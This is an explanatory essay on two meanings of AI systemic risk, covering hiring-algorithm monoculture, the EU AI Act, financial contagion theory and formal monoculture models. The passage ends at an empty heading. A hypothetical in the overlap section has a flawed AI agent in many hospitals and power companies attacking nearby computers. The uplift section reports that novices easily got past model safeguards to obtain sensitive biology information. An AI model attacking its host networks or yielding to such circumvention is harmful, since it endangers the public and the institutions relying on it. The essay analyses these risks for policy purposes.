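# Two meanings of AI systemic risk: correlated failure across many systems and severe hazard from one model

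## What systemic risk means in finance and in the AI Act

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it roughly means the danger that a whole financial system breaks down and takes the wider economy with it. Economists formalised the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, according to Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh's *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026), and it became central to EU financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Since 2024, the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has also used the term for certain risks from the most advanced AI models. The companies that develop these models must assess and reduce those risks. Financial regulation and the AI Act address different dangers, though these overlap in places.

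### A weapon and a job application

Suppose an AI model helps a person with little training build a biological weapon, and the person releases a pathogen that kills many people. This could happen even if no other AI model existed. It is an example of a severe model-level hazard, which is the risk that one model's capabilities or behaviour cause very large harm, regardless of what other models do.

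In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial of how much large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) help novices with laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading models, with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. There were signs of a smaller benefit, as 68.8% of the model users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. A pooled estimate of the gain on a typical task was about 1.4 times, but the margin of error included no gain at all.

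The gain was much larger on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, and nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting past the safeguards to obtain sensitive information. So the obstacle in mid-2025 seems to have been the laboratory work, and the trial is a weak guide to later models. The kind of risk is the same whatever its probability, because the harm would come through one model.

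A job seeker can apply for ten positions, each screened by a different tool, and be rejected for all ten. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) documents this pattern in 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, built all the screening algorithms. Applicants played online games, and for each client pymetrics trained a model to distinguish that client's current employees from random profiles in the pymetrics database by how they played. Forty-two of the models served more than one company, so a rejection at one meant a rejection at another. But different models also rejected the same people. Of the applicants who tried ten positions, 4% failed the screening at all ten.

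The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If those rejections were independent, about one in 6,000 people who submitted ten applications would be rejected every time, well below the observed 4%. This estimate is crude, since some positions are more selective than others and people who apply ten times may be unusual, but Bommasani and colleagues' own comparison also puts the rate above chance. They then looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. The assumption that those firms decided independently predicted the rate of universal rejection very accurately.

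The pymetrics models had much in common, which may explain the result. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, the vendor reused an applicant's results for up to 330 days, and all the models drew their negative examples from one database. The study did not test whether the games predict success at work, so it is harder to say how many of the rejections were mistakes. But in a simulation where each applicant applied for every position, every applicant was recommended by at least one model, which is evidence against the idea that some people were unsuitable everywhere.

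With each of these rejections, the applicant loses one chance at one job. The damage comes from the pattern across employers, which no one would find by looking at a single employer. This is correlated ecosystem risk, the risk that many AI systems or their users fail together because they share models, data, suppliers or error patterns, or because one failure spreads to others. Missing out on ten jobs is far milder than an epidemic, but severity does not distinguish the categories. If the tools ran hospitals or banks, the same kind of shared error could be disastrous.

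### Five firms with the same error rate

Correlated failure needs separate attention because firms that share a tool can all fail on the same case far more often than firms whose tools fail independently. If five firms each use a tool that fails on 10% of cases, such as by rejecting a good applicant, and the failures are independent, all five fail on the same case with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 cases. If the firms share one tool, all five fail whenever it does, which is once in 10 cases.

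| Firms that fail on the same case | Independent tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.049% | 90% |
| One | 32.805% | 0% |
| Two | 7.29% | 0% |
| Three | 0.81% | 0% |
| Four | 0.045% | 0% |
| All five | 0.001% | 10% |
| Expected number of failures per case | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bottom row is the most important. The expected number of failures is 0.5 whether the tools are independent (5 × 0.1) or shared (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0). An auditor who tests each firm's tool alone will measure a 10% error rate at all five firms either way, and measuring those rates more precisely won't show whether the firms share a tool. To find out, the auditor has to run the same cases through all five tools and count how often they fail together.

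Sharing a tool also has an advantage, visible in the top row. With independent tools, 41% of cases go wrong at one or more firms, compared with only 10% with a shared tool. The total amount of error is the same, but it falls on fewer people, and every firm gets their cases wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) puts their complaint in moral terms: people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject the arrangement, provided that a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than shift it to others.

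Most real tools lie somewhere between the two columns, and even a little dependence makes joint failure much more likely. Suppose the five tools behave as a single tool on one case in ten and fail independently on the other nine. Each tool still fails 10% of the time, but all five now fail together about once in 100 cases, a thousand times as often as under full independence. Buying AI tools from different developers does not guarantee independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors tend to be correlated.

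### The two legal definitions

The EU's financial definition stands in Article 2(c) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board. The Board's task is macroprudential oversight, meaning that it watches over the stability of the financial system as a whole, while other authorities supervise individual banks and insurers. In plain words, systemic risk is the risk of a disruption in the financial system that could do serious damage to the real economy of the Union, or of one or more member states, and to the working of the EU's internal market. "Financial system" covers all financial institutions, markets, products and market infrastructures. The definition adds that any type of intermediary, market or infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree. (This is the wording since a 2019 amendment. Writers on the AI Act,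 Hacker and colleagues among them, often quote the shorter text of 2010.)

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

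A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Researchers often call it a "foundation model". A model that drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions qualifies, but the pymetrics models, which sorted game results into two groups, would not.

The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A downstream provider is a company that builds a product on the model, and may be the model's provider or a customer. The value chain runs from the model's provider through the firms that build on the model to the final users, and a fault in the model can pass all the way along it. For example, a laboratory might sell access to a language model to a software company, which uses it to build a tool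 that employers buy to read applicants' CVs.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Reach means how widely people and firms use a model, directly or through products built on it. Article 3 doesn't define "reach" or "value chain", but the political agreement behind the Act set a threshold for reach, presuming a high impact once a provider had made a model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

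"Systemic risk" is easy to confuse with the Act's older category of "high-risk" systems, which depends on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes CV-sorting software for recruitment, credit scoring and safety components in transport in this category. A simple program can therefore be high-risk even if it has no high-impact capabilities.

### Where the meanings overlap

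A risk can be both a severe model-level hazard and a correlated ecosystem risk. For example, a very capable model could be working as an agent, acting on its own inside the networks of many hospitals and power companies, when a flaw in its training leads every copy to attack the computers around it. The model's abilities would make the attack dangerous, and it would hit many institutions at once because they all depend on the same model. Hacker and colleagues give a less dramatic example, in which a leading language model produces biased output and the bias affects hiring, lending and content moderation because hundreds of applications rely on that model. Most of the damage in their example depends on how many institutions have adopted the model.

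Other risks fit only one description. The bioweapon case involves only one system, and the pymetrics case involves no model that is dangerous by itself. Many AI failures fit neither description, such as a shop's chatbot quoting the wrong refund policy to a customer. Likewise, a risk can meet both legal definitions, only one, or neither. A fault in an advanced model that many banks rely on might threaten the financial system and also meet the test of Article 3(65), depending on how one reads "specific to".

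### How the term entered the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned some uses, set strict rules for high-risk ones and required transparency in others, but it had no tier for general-purpose models. As Kutterer explains in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024), the firms that supplied pre-trained models only had to cooperate with the companies that used them. The Commission had in mind narrow models, trained for a task such as classifying images.

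The member states' governments changed course more than once while negotiating in the Council. Their draft excluded general-purpose AI under Slovenia's presidency, then gained a separate title on it under France's. The position the Council adopted on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, still tied the duties to high-risk uses. The European Parliament, which was slower and had time to react, voted in June 2023 for duties on all foundation models, whatever their use. These included reducing foreseeable risks to health, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment.

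The term "systemic risk" entered the AI Act with the political agreement of 8 December 2023. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, stresses that this was late in the drafting and calls the addition hasty. The negotiators had considered computing thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations before choosing 10^25. They had a precedent for the structure in the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which puts general duties on all platforms and heavier duties concerning systemic risks on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act similarly sets basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties for providers of the most advanced models. This precedent probably explains the choice of term better than direct borrowing from banking law does.

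The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's timeline. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that sets out how providers can meet their duties and lists risks that they must always assess. More than 25 companies signed it that year, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In return, they get less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance in other ways, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*.

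In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the duties for high-risk systems, which now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, but leaves the definition of systemic risk unchanged. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, ask for access to a model to test it, require a provider to reduce a risk, ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves these powers for cases where talks are not enough.

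## How financial theory explains system-wide failure

Economists who study banking crises agree that systemic risk concerns a whole system, but they disagree about what makes a crisis systemic. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, define systemic risk as the risk of a breakdown in an entire system rather than in individual parts, and they take co-movement of the parts as evidence for it. In banking, this means many banks failing at around the same time. This can happen because one bank's failure causes others to fail, or because the same recession hits them all.

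Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, defines systemic risk more narrowly. A shock, such as the failure of a bank or a market, must set off a chain of further failures or large losses, which must then make it harder or more expensive for companies to raise money. (Hacker and colleagues credit Schwarcz with an older wording about "successive losses along a chain", but he was quoting a 1996 article by Kaufman as one of several definitions he found inconsistent.) Schwarcz excludes normal market swings, which hurt nearly every investor and which no one can avoid by diversifying. He also warns against using "systemic" as a political label for any large financial failure. Kaufman and Scott would therefore count a recession in which many banks fail as systemic, while Schwarcz would do so only if those failures set off others and made capital scarcer or more expensive.

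### Failure along a chain

Suppose bank A owes 8 million euros to bank B, and B owes 8 million to bank C. B and C each have capital of 5 million. Capital is the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts, so it is the loss the bank can take before it becomes insolvent. A goes bankrupt and pays B nothing. B loses 8 million, which is more than its capital, and fails. If B then pays C nothing, C loses 8 million and fails too, although it had no dealings with A. Economists use the term "contagion" for this spread of failure through financial links.

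With capital of 10, B would have lost 8, kept 2 and paid C in full, and the chain would have stopped there. Kaufman and Scott point out that for the chain to continue, the losses have to exceed the capital of every bank along the way.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that creditors recover nothing. If B recovers 60% of its claim on A, it loses only 3.2 and survives. Even if B recovers nothing and fails, its shortfall is only 3. If C is B's only creditor and B's other assets keep their value, C loses 3 and survives. Each bank's capital absorbs part of the loss, so the loss shrinks as it passes from bank to bank, unless the bankruptcies themselves destroy value, for example through hurried sales.

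This may be why long chains of bank failures seem to be rare. Kaufman and Scott describe Furfine's simulation of what would have happened if the largest borrower in the US overnight lending market had failed in early 1998. Two to six other banks, together holding less than 1% of all bank assets, would have become insolvent if creditors had lost 40% of their claims, and none would have if creditors had lost 5%.

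When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest US bank, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposited money with it or lent to it. The government protected all its creditors, so the losses did not spread to those banks. Congressional staff later estimated that 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, and none if creditors had lost 10 cents.

Kaufman and Scott wrote before the crisis of 2008, though, and the older history is disputed. They argue that runs and contagion rarely, if ever, destroyed sound banks in the Great Depression. Schwarcz thinks that bank failures in that period did bring down many otherwise solvent banks. He cites Richardson, who attributes between a third and a half of the failures to contagion and chains of illiquidity, but acknowledges that Calomiris and Mason disagree.

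### Failure from a shared exposure

Now suppose five banks have no dealings with one another. Each has capital of 5 and holds 20 of the same asset, such as bonds that depend on mortgages in one region. If the price of the bonds falls by 30%, each bank loses 6, which is more than its capital, and all five fail. None of them caused the others to fail, and a supervisor who had looked for loans between them would have found none.

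This is common exposure. Capital of 10 would again have saved every bank. Holding different assets would also have helped, since a 30% fall in one asset would then have made only one bank fail. Following the usual advice to diversify would make each bank safer, since a bank with 4 in each of five assets loses only 1.2 when one of them falls 30%. But if all five banks do this, they hold the same portfolio, so any shock large enough to make one fail will make them all fail.

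A shared exposure can also create contagion between banks that have no contracts with each other. For example, a sixth bank might have capital of 5 and hold 16 of the same bonds. The 30% fall costs it 4.8, so it survives. Then the failed banks' creditors sell their bonds quickly, which deepens the fall to 35%. The sixth bank has now lost 5.6 and fails. In *CoVaR*, a paper on measuring systemic risk, Adrian and Brunnermeier consider indirect effects like this one larger than those that run through contracts.

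The US Federal Reserve feared such a spiral in 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to default. If the fund had defaulted, many of its trading partners would have tried to close out their positions at once, driving prices down and increasing everyone's losses. To prevent this, the Federal Reserve brokered a settlement of the fund's debts.

Kaufman and Scott find that common shocks are more frequent than chain reactions. US banks have tended to fail in clusters after a slump in farming, property or oil, and trouble at one bank has spread almost only to banks with similar exposures. Depositors and investors cannot tell at first which banks share the failed bank's exposure, so they pull their money from every bank that looks similar and sort out the sound ones later. In the US evidence, the share prices of unaffected banks recovered within a day or two.

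### Five sources of systemic risk

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for a scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, divides the sources of systemic risk in finance into five. Two of them are common exposure and interconnectedness. Interconnectedness includes chains like the one from A to C and hubs, where many small institutions deal with one large one. A hub is also a common exposure, because if it gets into trouble, so do all the institutions around it. The insurer AIG had become something like a hub by 2008. Even its trading partners could not see most of its exposures, and they rushed to close their positions when it began to struggle.

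A liquidity mismatch arises when an institution promises quick access to money that is tied up for years, as banks do when they use deposits that customers can withdraw on any day to make long-term loans. If too many customers want their money at once, a bank has to sell its loans at a loss, and it may fail even if the borrowers would all have repaid. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others. Most people pay no attention to their bank's health until a shock makes them doubt it, and then a run on one bank can quickly spread to others.

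A lack of substitutes makes a failure worse because customers can't switch to another provider. Card payments rely on a couple of networks, and some derivatives markets depend on a central clearing house. Cecchetti and colleagues also give an example from outside finance, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 (their report says 2025). It disabled millions of Windows devices, and people had to repair each one by hand.

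The last source is leverage, or borrowing relative to one's own funds. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 5 becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than 5% of their value. With capital of 20, it could survive a loss of 20%. Leverage also amplifies booms and busts. When asset prices rise, borrowers have more collateral and can borrow more, which pushes prices up further. When prices fall, borrowers sell assets at the same time to reduce their debt, which pushes prices down further.

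Banks take on too much systemic risk partly because other people bear some of the cost. Owners can lose no more than they invested, and governments insure deposits and rescue some banks. Schwarcz compares this to a shared pasture that everyone overgrazes, because no single firm gains enough from holding back to make it worthwhile.

### Measuring a bank's part in a crisis

Banks usually measure their own risk with value at risk, or VaR, the loss that they will not exceed with a given probability. If a bank's weekly 99% VaR is 12%, it should lose more than 12% in only one week out of 100. But this number describes the bank in isolation. Adrian and Brunnermeier's measure, Delta-CoVaR, shows how much worse the outlook for the whole financial system is when a particular bank is in distress. At the 99% level, it is:

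ΔCoVaR₉₉(system | i) = VaR₉₉(system | Xᵢ = VaR₉₉ of i) − VaR₉₉(system | Xᵢ = VaR₅₀ of i)

Here Xᵢ is the loss of bank i. The first term is the system's value at risk when bank i has one of its worst weeks, and the second is the system's value at risk when bank i has a typical week.

If losses follow a normal distribution, Delta-CoVaR is about 2.33 × σ × ρ, where σ is the standard deviation of the system's losses and ρ is the correlation between the bank's losses and the system's. If σ is 3%, a bank with a correlation of 0.8 has a Delta-CoVaR of 5.6 percentage points, and a bank with a correlation of 0.2 has one of 1.4. The formula does not include the bank's own volatility, so a cautious bank whose losses closely track the system's can have a higher Delta-CoVaR than a reckless bank whose bets are unlike anyone else's.

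Real losses are more extreme than a normal distribution implies, so Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated Delta-CoVaR from the weekly share returns of 1,823 US financial institutions between 1971 and 2013. Higher leverage, larger size and greater liquidity mismatch all predicted a higher value. A forward-looking version, using data up to the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the Delta-CoVaR they measured during the 2007–09 crisis.

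Delta-CoVaR cannot show why a bank and the financial system are in distress at the same time. The bank may be spreading losses to others, or they may all hold the same bad asset. Adrian and Brunnermeier see the measure as an analytical tool and advise regulators not to use it as an explicit target.

Regulators use a simpler score to identify the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, bases the score on 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories.

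| Category | What supervisors add up |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country |
| Interconnectedness | Assets and liabilities within the financial system; securities outstanding |
| Substitutability | Assets in custody for clients; payments; underwriting; trading volume |
| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives; assets that are hard to value; securities held for trading or sale |

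For each indicator, supervisors calculate a bank's share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. A share of 3% gives 300 points. They average the points across indicators, and a bank that scores above 130 must be able to absorb larger losses than other banks.

The Committee states that the score should reflect the impact of a bank's failure, not its likelihood. Supervisors can adjust a score in exceptional cases, but not because they think the bank is risky. A very large, very safe bank will therefore rank above a small bank that is about to collapse.

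The two measures treat groups of similar banks differently. Suppose a bank with a score of 400 splits into four identical banks. Because the score is based mainly on market share, each new bank would score about 100, below the cut-off, though all four would still fail in the same circumstances. Each would have the same Delta-CoVaR as the original bank. Adrian and Brunnermeier describe such banks as "systemic as a herd", since none of them matters much alone but they are dangerous together.

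### How well the theory fits AI

Common exposure carries over best to AI. Firms that rely on the same AI model are in much the same position as the five banks with the same bonds, because a flaw in the model can harm them all at once, as a fall in the bonds' price would harm the banks. Cecchetti and colleagues note that conventional stress tests, which trace what banks owe one another, do not capture this risk well. The models of employers who used pymetrics could reject the same applicants even if the employers had no dealings with one another.

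Diversification probably has the same drawback in AI as in finance. A firm might reduce its own errors by combining the answers of several popular models, but if every firm combines the same models, the firms will still tend to fail on the same cases. AI is also harder to supervise, because a shared error in judging job applicants can go on for years before anyone notices, whereas banks find out about a fall in the price of a traded bond almost immediately.

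The idea of missing substitutes also applies to AI. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that a few companies supply the models behind thousands of firms' products, that new suppliers face enormous costs, and that switching is expensive. How serious this is depends on how the model is used. A firm that uses a model to draft letters can do without it for a day, but a hospital that has reorganised its work around one may not be able to.

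Interconnectedness applies less neatly to AI systems. They can pass errors to one another, as when one program writes a false report and others act on it, but nothing in this chain works quite like capital. In the bank example, 10 of capital was enough to stop a loss of 8, and losses tended to shrink as they spread. An error in a report does not shrink when other programs copy it, and one of them may turn it into a much larger loss. Human checks either stop an error or miss it, and there is no obvious way to calculate how much checking is enough.

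Liquidity mismatch matters mainly when the users of AI are financial firms. For example, investors might discover a flaw in a popular model and all rush to sell the assets they had bought based on its output. In a bank run, each withdrawal drains money that the remaining customers are counting on. Customers who stop using a model do not normally make it worse for those who stay, so the model itself is not vulnerable to a run in the same way.

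Of the financial sources of systemic risk, leverage applies least well to AI models. A model has no debts or capital, so it cannot become insolvent. AI can still make investors' leverage more dangerous, for instance by leading indebted investors to sell at the same time. Cecchetti and colleagues matched features of AI with the five sources of systemic risk and ranked leverage as the least prominent. The ranking rests on their judgement, and they did not estimate the size of any of the effects.

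The measures have a similar problem. Delta-CoVaR needs a long record of losses in a common unit, which share prices provide for banks. A wrongful rejection and a wrong diagnosis have no common unit. But the question behind the measure, what happens to the rest of a system when one part is in trouble, also applies to AI. Given that one of the five tools from the earlier example has failed, the chance that a particular other tool has also failed is still 10% if the tools are independent. It rises to 19% if they behave as a single tool on one case in ten, and to 100% if they are copies of one tool.

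Carey sees a more basic difference in where the risk comes from. He argues that systemic risk in finance arises inside the system, from the way institutions depend on one another, while risk from general-purpose AI also comes from outside, through the models' contact with society. His examples include the erosion of democratic processes and the reinforcement of inequality. If the contrast is about what starts a crisis, it is too sharp, because the clusters of bank failures that Kaufman and Scott describe often began with a shock from outside banking, such as a fall in oil prices. It holds up better for how harm spreads and where it ends up. Trouble spreads between banks through contracts, asset prices and nervous depositors, while a false story written by a model can spread among people who have never used AI.

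The "system" is also harder to define in AI than in finance. Hacker and colleagues argue that finance works within fairly well-defined limits, while AI systems are made of parts whose workings are hidden and whose outputs affect later behaviour. Finance has feedback too, as the leverage cycle shows. The lack of a clear boundary is a bigger obstacle. A supervisor can list the banks in a country, but would struggle to list every organisation that depends on a particular model, especially when the model is built into another company's product.

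Severe model-level hazards have a partial counterpart in finance. Kaufman and Scott found that some economists use "systemic risk" for a big shock that hits most of an economy almost at once, without specifying how the damage spreads. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen would fit this definition because it would strike banks, hospitals and employers alike. But the shock has to affect the whole system rather than a few institutions. If someone used a model to make a weapon that killed hundreds of people in one city, and the damage went no further, the attack would not be systemic in any of the financial senses.

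## Formal models of many decision-makers using the same algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture is a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop that everyone has planted. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used a model with no external shock to show that a shared algorithm can do harm even in normal times.

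### Two firms and one pool of candidates

In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither can observe it. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of those of the other firm's evaluator, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking if they both use it. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available. Candidates accept any offer.

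Suppose there are three candidates. Maya is excellent, and the other two are equally poor. A human evaluator ranks Maya first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, so it is the more accurate tool. The order of the two poor candidates is random. A firm's chance of hiring Maya is then:

| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its evaluator |
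|---|---|---|
| This firm uses the algorithm | 40% | 47.5% |
| This firm uses its evaluator | 38% | 41.25% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring Maya, compared with 41.25% if both had kept their evaluators. The chance that either firm hires her falls from 82.5% to 80%, even though both have switched to a better tool.

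The loss arises at the second hire. If both firms use the algorithm, Maya is still available after the first hire 40% of the time, but the second firm hires her in only half of those cases because it uses the same mistaken ranking. If both use evaluators, she is still available 50% of the time, but the second firm has a fresh ranking and hires her in 65% of those cases. It misses her only if its evaluator ranks her last, or second behind the other remaining candidate. So both firms miss her 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time with the algorithm and 0.5 × 0.35 = 17.5% of the time with evaluators.

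The best outcome, an 85.5% chance that someone hires Maya, occurs when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its own evaluator. But the firm with the evaluator would gain by switching to the algorithm. The harm also depends on the algorithm being only modestly better than the evaluators. If it ranked Maya last less than 17.5% of the time, both firms would be better off sharing it than using their evaluators.

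### The general theorem

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under much broader assumptions. A tool's accuracy must vary smoothly, its ranking must approach the true one as accuracy increases, and a more accurate tool must have a better top candidate on average, even after some candidates have left the pool. They then add two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on a list is better on average than the runner-up on that list. This makes a fresh opinion valuable to the firm that hires second.
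- The firm that hires second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking, since better people are then still available.

Under these conditions, for any level of evaluator accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose regardless of what the other does. Yet the total value of the two firms' hires would be higher if both used evaluators.

The proof starts from the accuracy at which a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm is indifferent between the algorithm and its own evaluator. Let U_H be the expected value of the hire for a firm that goes first with an evaluator. Let U_AH be the expected value for a firm that goes second with an evaluator after a competitor that used the algorithm, and U_HH the same after a competitor that used an evaluator. The total value of the two hires is W_AA if both firms use the algorithm and W_HH if both use evaluators.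 At the point of indifference:

W_AA = U_H + U_AH < U_H + U_HH = W_HH

The first equality expresses the indifference, and the inequality follows from the condition about weaker competition. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer it, but the total is still below W_HH.

The two conditions hold for some kinds of ranking errors but not others. They always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates whose scores contain normally distributed errors. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case, with 15 candidates and errors from a Laplace distribution, where a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor than by using an equally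 accurate independent one. A Laplace distribution produces large errors more often than a normal distribution.

The losses in the examples are small. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, total quality was about 4% lower in one case. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with evaluators.

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, for any number of firms and ranking tools, the best possible choice of tools yields at most twice the total value that firms reach when each pursues its own interest. They conclude that monoculture is "not that bad", though their result still allows a loss of almost half the possible value. (Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, is a different person.)

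The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that a tool is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly. If the correct order can be only 80% as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises from 2 to about 2.6. If tools can make any kind of error, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. So the proof is least reassuring about tools that consistently rank some good candidates below worse ones, which is what critics of monoculture fear most.

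Firms that share a ranking may also waste effort by all interviewing the same people. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that they can do far better if they account for this congestion instead of interviewing the top scorers.

### Shut out of a whole sector

The value of the people hired is only part of the story, because a shared algorithm also affects those it rejects. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, ask whether an arbitrary algorithm wrongs them. By "arbitrary" they mean that the algorithm serves its user's own aims poorly. For example, if the few graduates of one college in the training data happened to be bad employees, the algorithm might reject every later applicant from that college. Creel and Hellman argue that a single employer who uses such an algorithm does not wrong the applicants. The employer is being inefficient, but people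 have no general duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. (Rejecting someone because of race is wrong, but not because it is arbitrary.)

They think this changes when many employers use the same rule, because an applicant may then lose access to a large part of working life. The seriousness depends on how much of the sector the rule covers and how important the sector is. Exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide. Even a rule that predicts good work may not justify it, since its accuracy may show only that the rule suits the employers.

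Breaking up a dominant vendor might not solve the problem, because different algorithms can learn the same accidental patterns from the same data. Creel and Hellman note that medical algorithms in the US draw disproportionately on patients from three states. They propose adding randomness instead. Often several models are equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. An employer could choose among them at random for each decision, with little or no downside, so that the same qualified person would not be rejected every time.

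In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) make a related argument using Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, which are decision points that people must pass to reach opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and strictly bars those who fail, and legitimate if there is a good justification for it. Fishkin discusses an imaginary society in which only warriors enjoy wealth and respect, and everyone takes the same test at sixteen to become one. Even if every child had the same training, those whose talents lay elsewhere would have no route to a good life. Jain and colleagues conclude that severe bottlenecks call for action even when they are legitimate, which would mean that accuracy is not a sufficient defence of a shared hiring algorithm.

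But they do not value a variety of algorithms for its own sake. They imagine a society where a single algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% every year, and they find this acceptable because everyone has repeated chances. A market with 50 vendors would not satisfy them if all the vendors' tools favoured the same people.

### A fixed number of jobs

In the example with Maya, one of the three candidates goes without a job whichever tools the firms use. Peng and Garg (2023) base the main reply to the exclusion argument on this point in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*. If firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill, a shared algorithm changes which candidates miss out but not how many.

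In the model, applicants differ in value and have their own preferences among firms. Each firm sees an applicant's value plus a random error, which is the same at every firm under monoculture and independent across firms under polyculture, where each firm uses a different algorithm. All firms settle on the same cutoff score, and applicants take the offer they like best. With independent errors, an applicant needs only one lucky score to get a job, so the cutoff has to be higher to keep the number of hires the same.

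In one of Peng and Garg's examples, applicants' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, scoring errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and there are jobs for half the applicants. With a shared score, the cutoff is 0.5, and an applicant's chance of a job equals their value. With independent scores, the cutoff approaches 1 as the number of firms grows, and almost all the jobs go to the half of applicants with higher values.

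| | Shared score | Independent scores, very many firms |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants without a job | 50% | 50% |
| Applicants who get their first choice | 50% | 12.5% |
| Average value of the people hired | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Chance of a job for an applicant of value 0.7 | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| Chance of first choice for that applicant | 70% | 20% |

Firms do worse with the shared score, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. But applicants who get jobs are happier with them, because a good score brings offers from every firm. Peng and Garg therefore find that applicants do better on average under monoculture, measured by how highly they rank the firm that hires them. The shared score gives the applicant of value 0.7 a much better chance of their favourite job but also a 30% chance of no job, so someone who badly needs work would prefer independent scores. An applicant of value 0.3 would prefer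 the shared score, which gives them a 30% chance of a job instead of almost none.

Independent scores sort people this well only if very large errors are rare, as they are in a normal distribution. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, by Raghavan and Brian Hedden, describes a later result by Peng and Garg: when very large errors are common, an applicant's best score mostly reflects luck, and with enough firms polyculture becomes a lottery. Independent scores also reward people who can afford to apply to many places. Peng and Garg note that US students who sent 15 or more college applications in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

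### Where the arguments part ways

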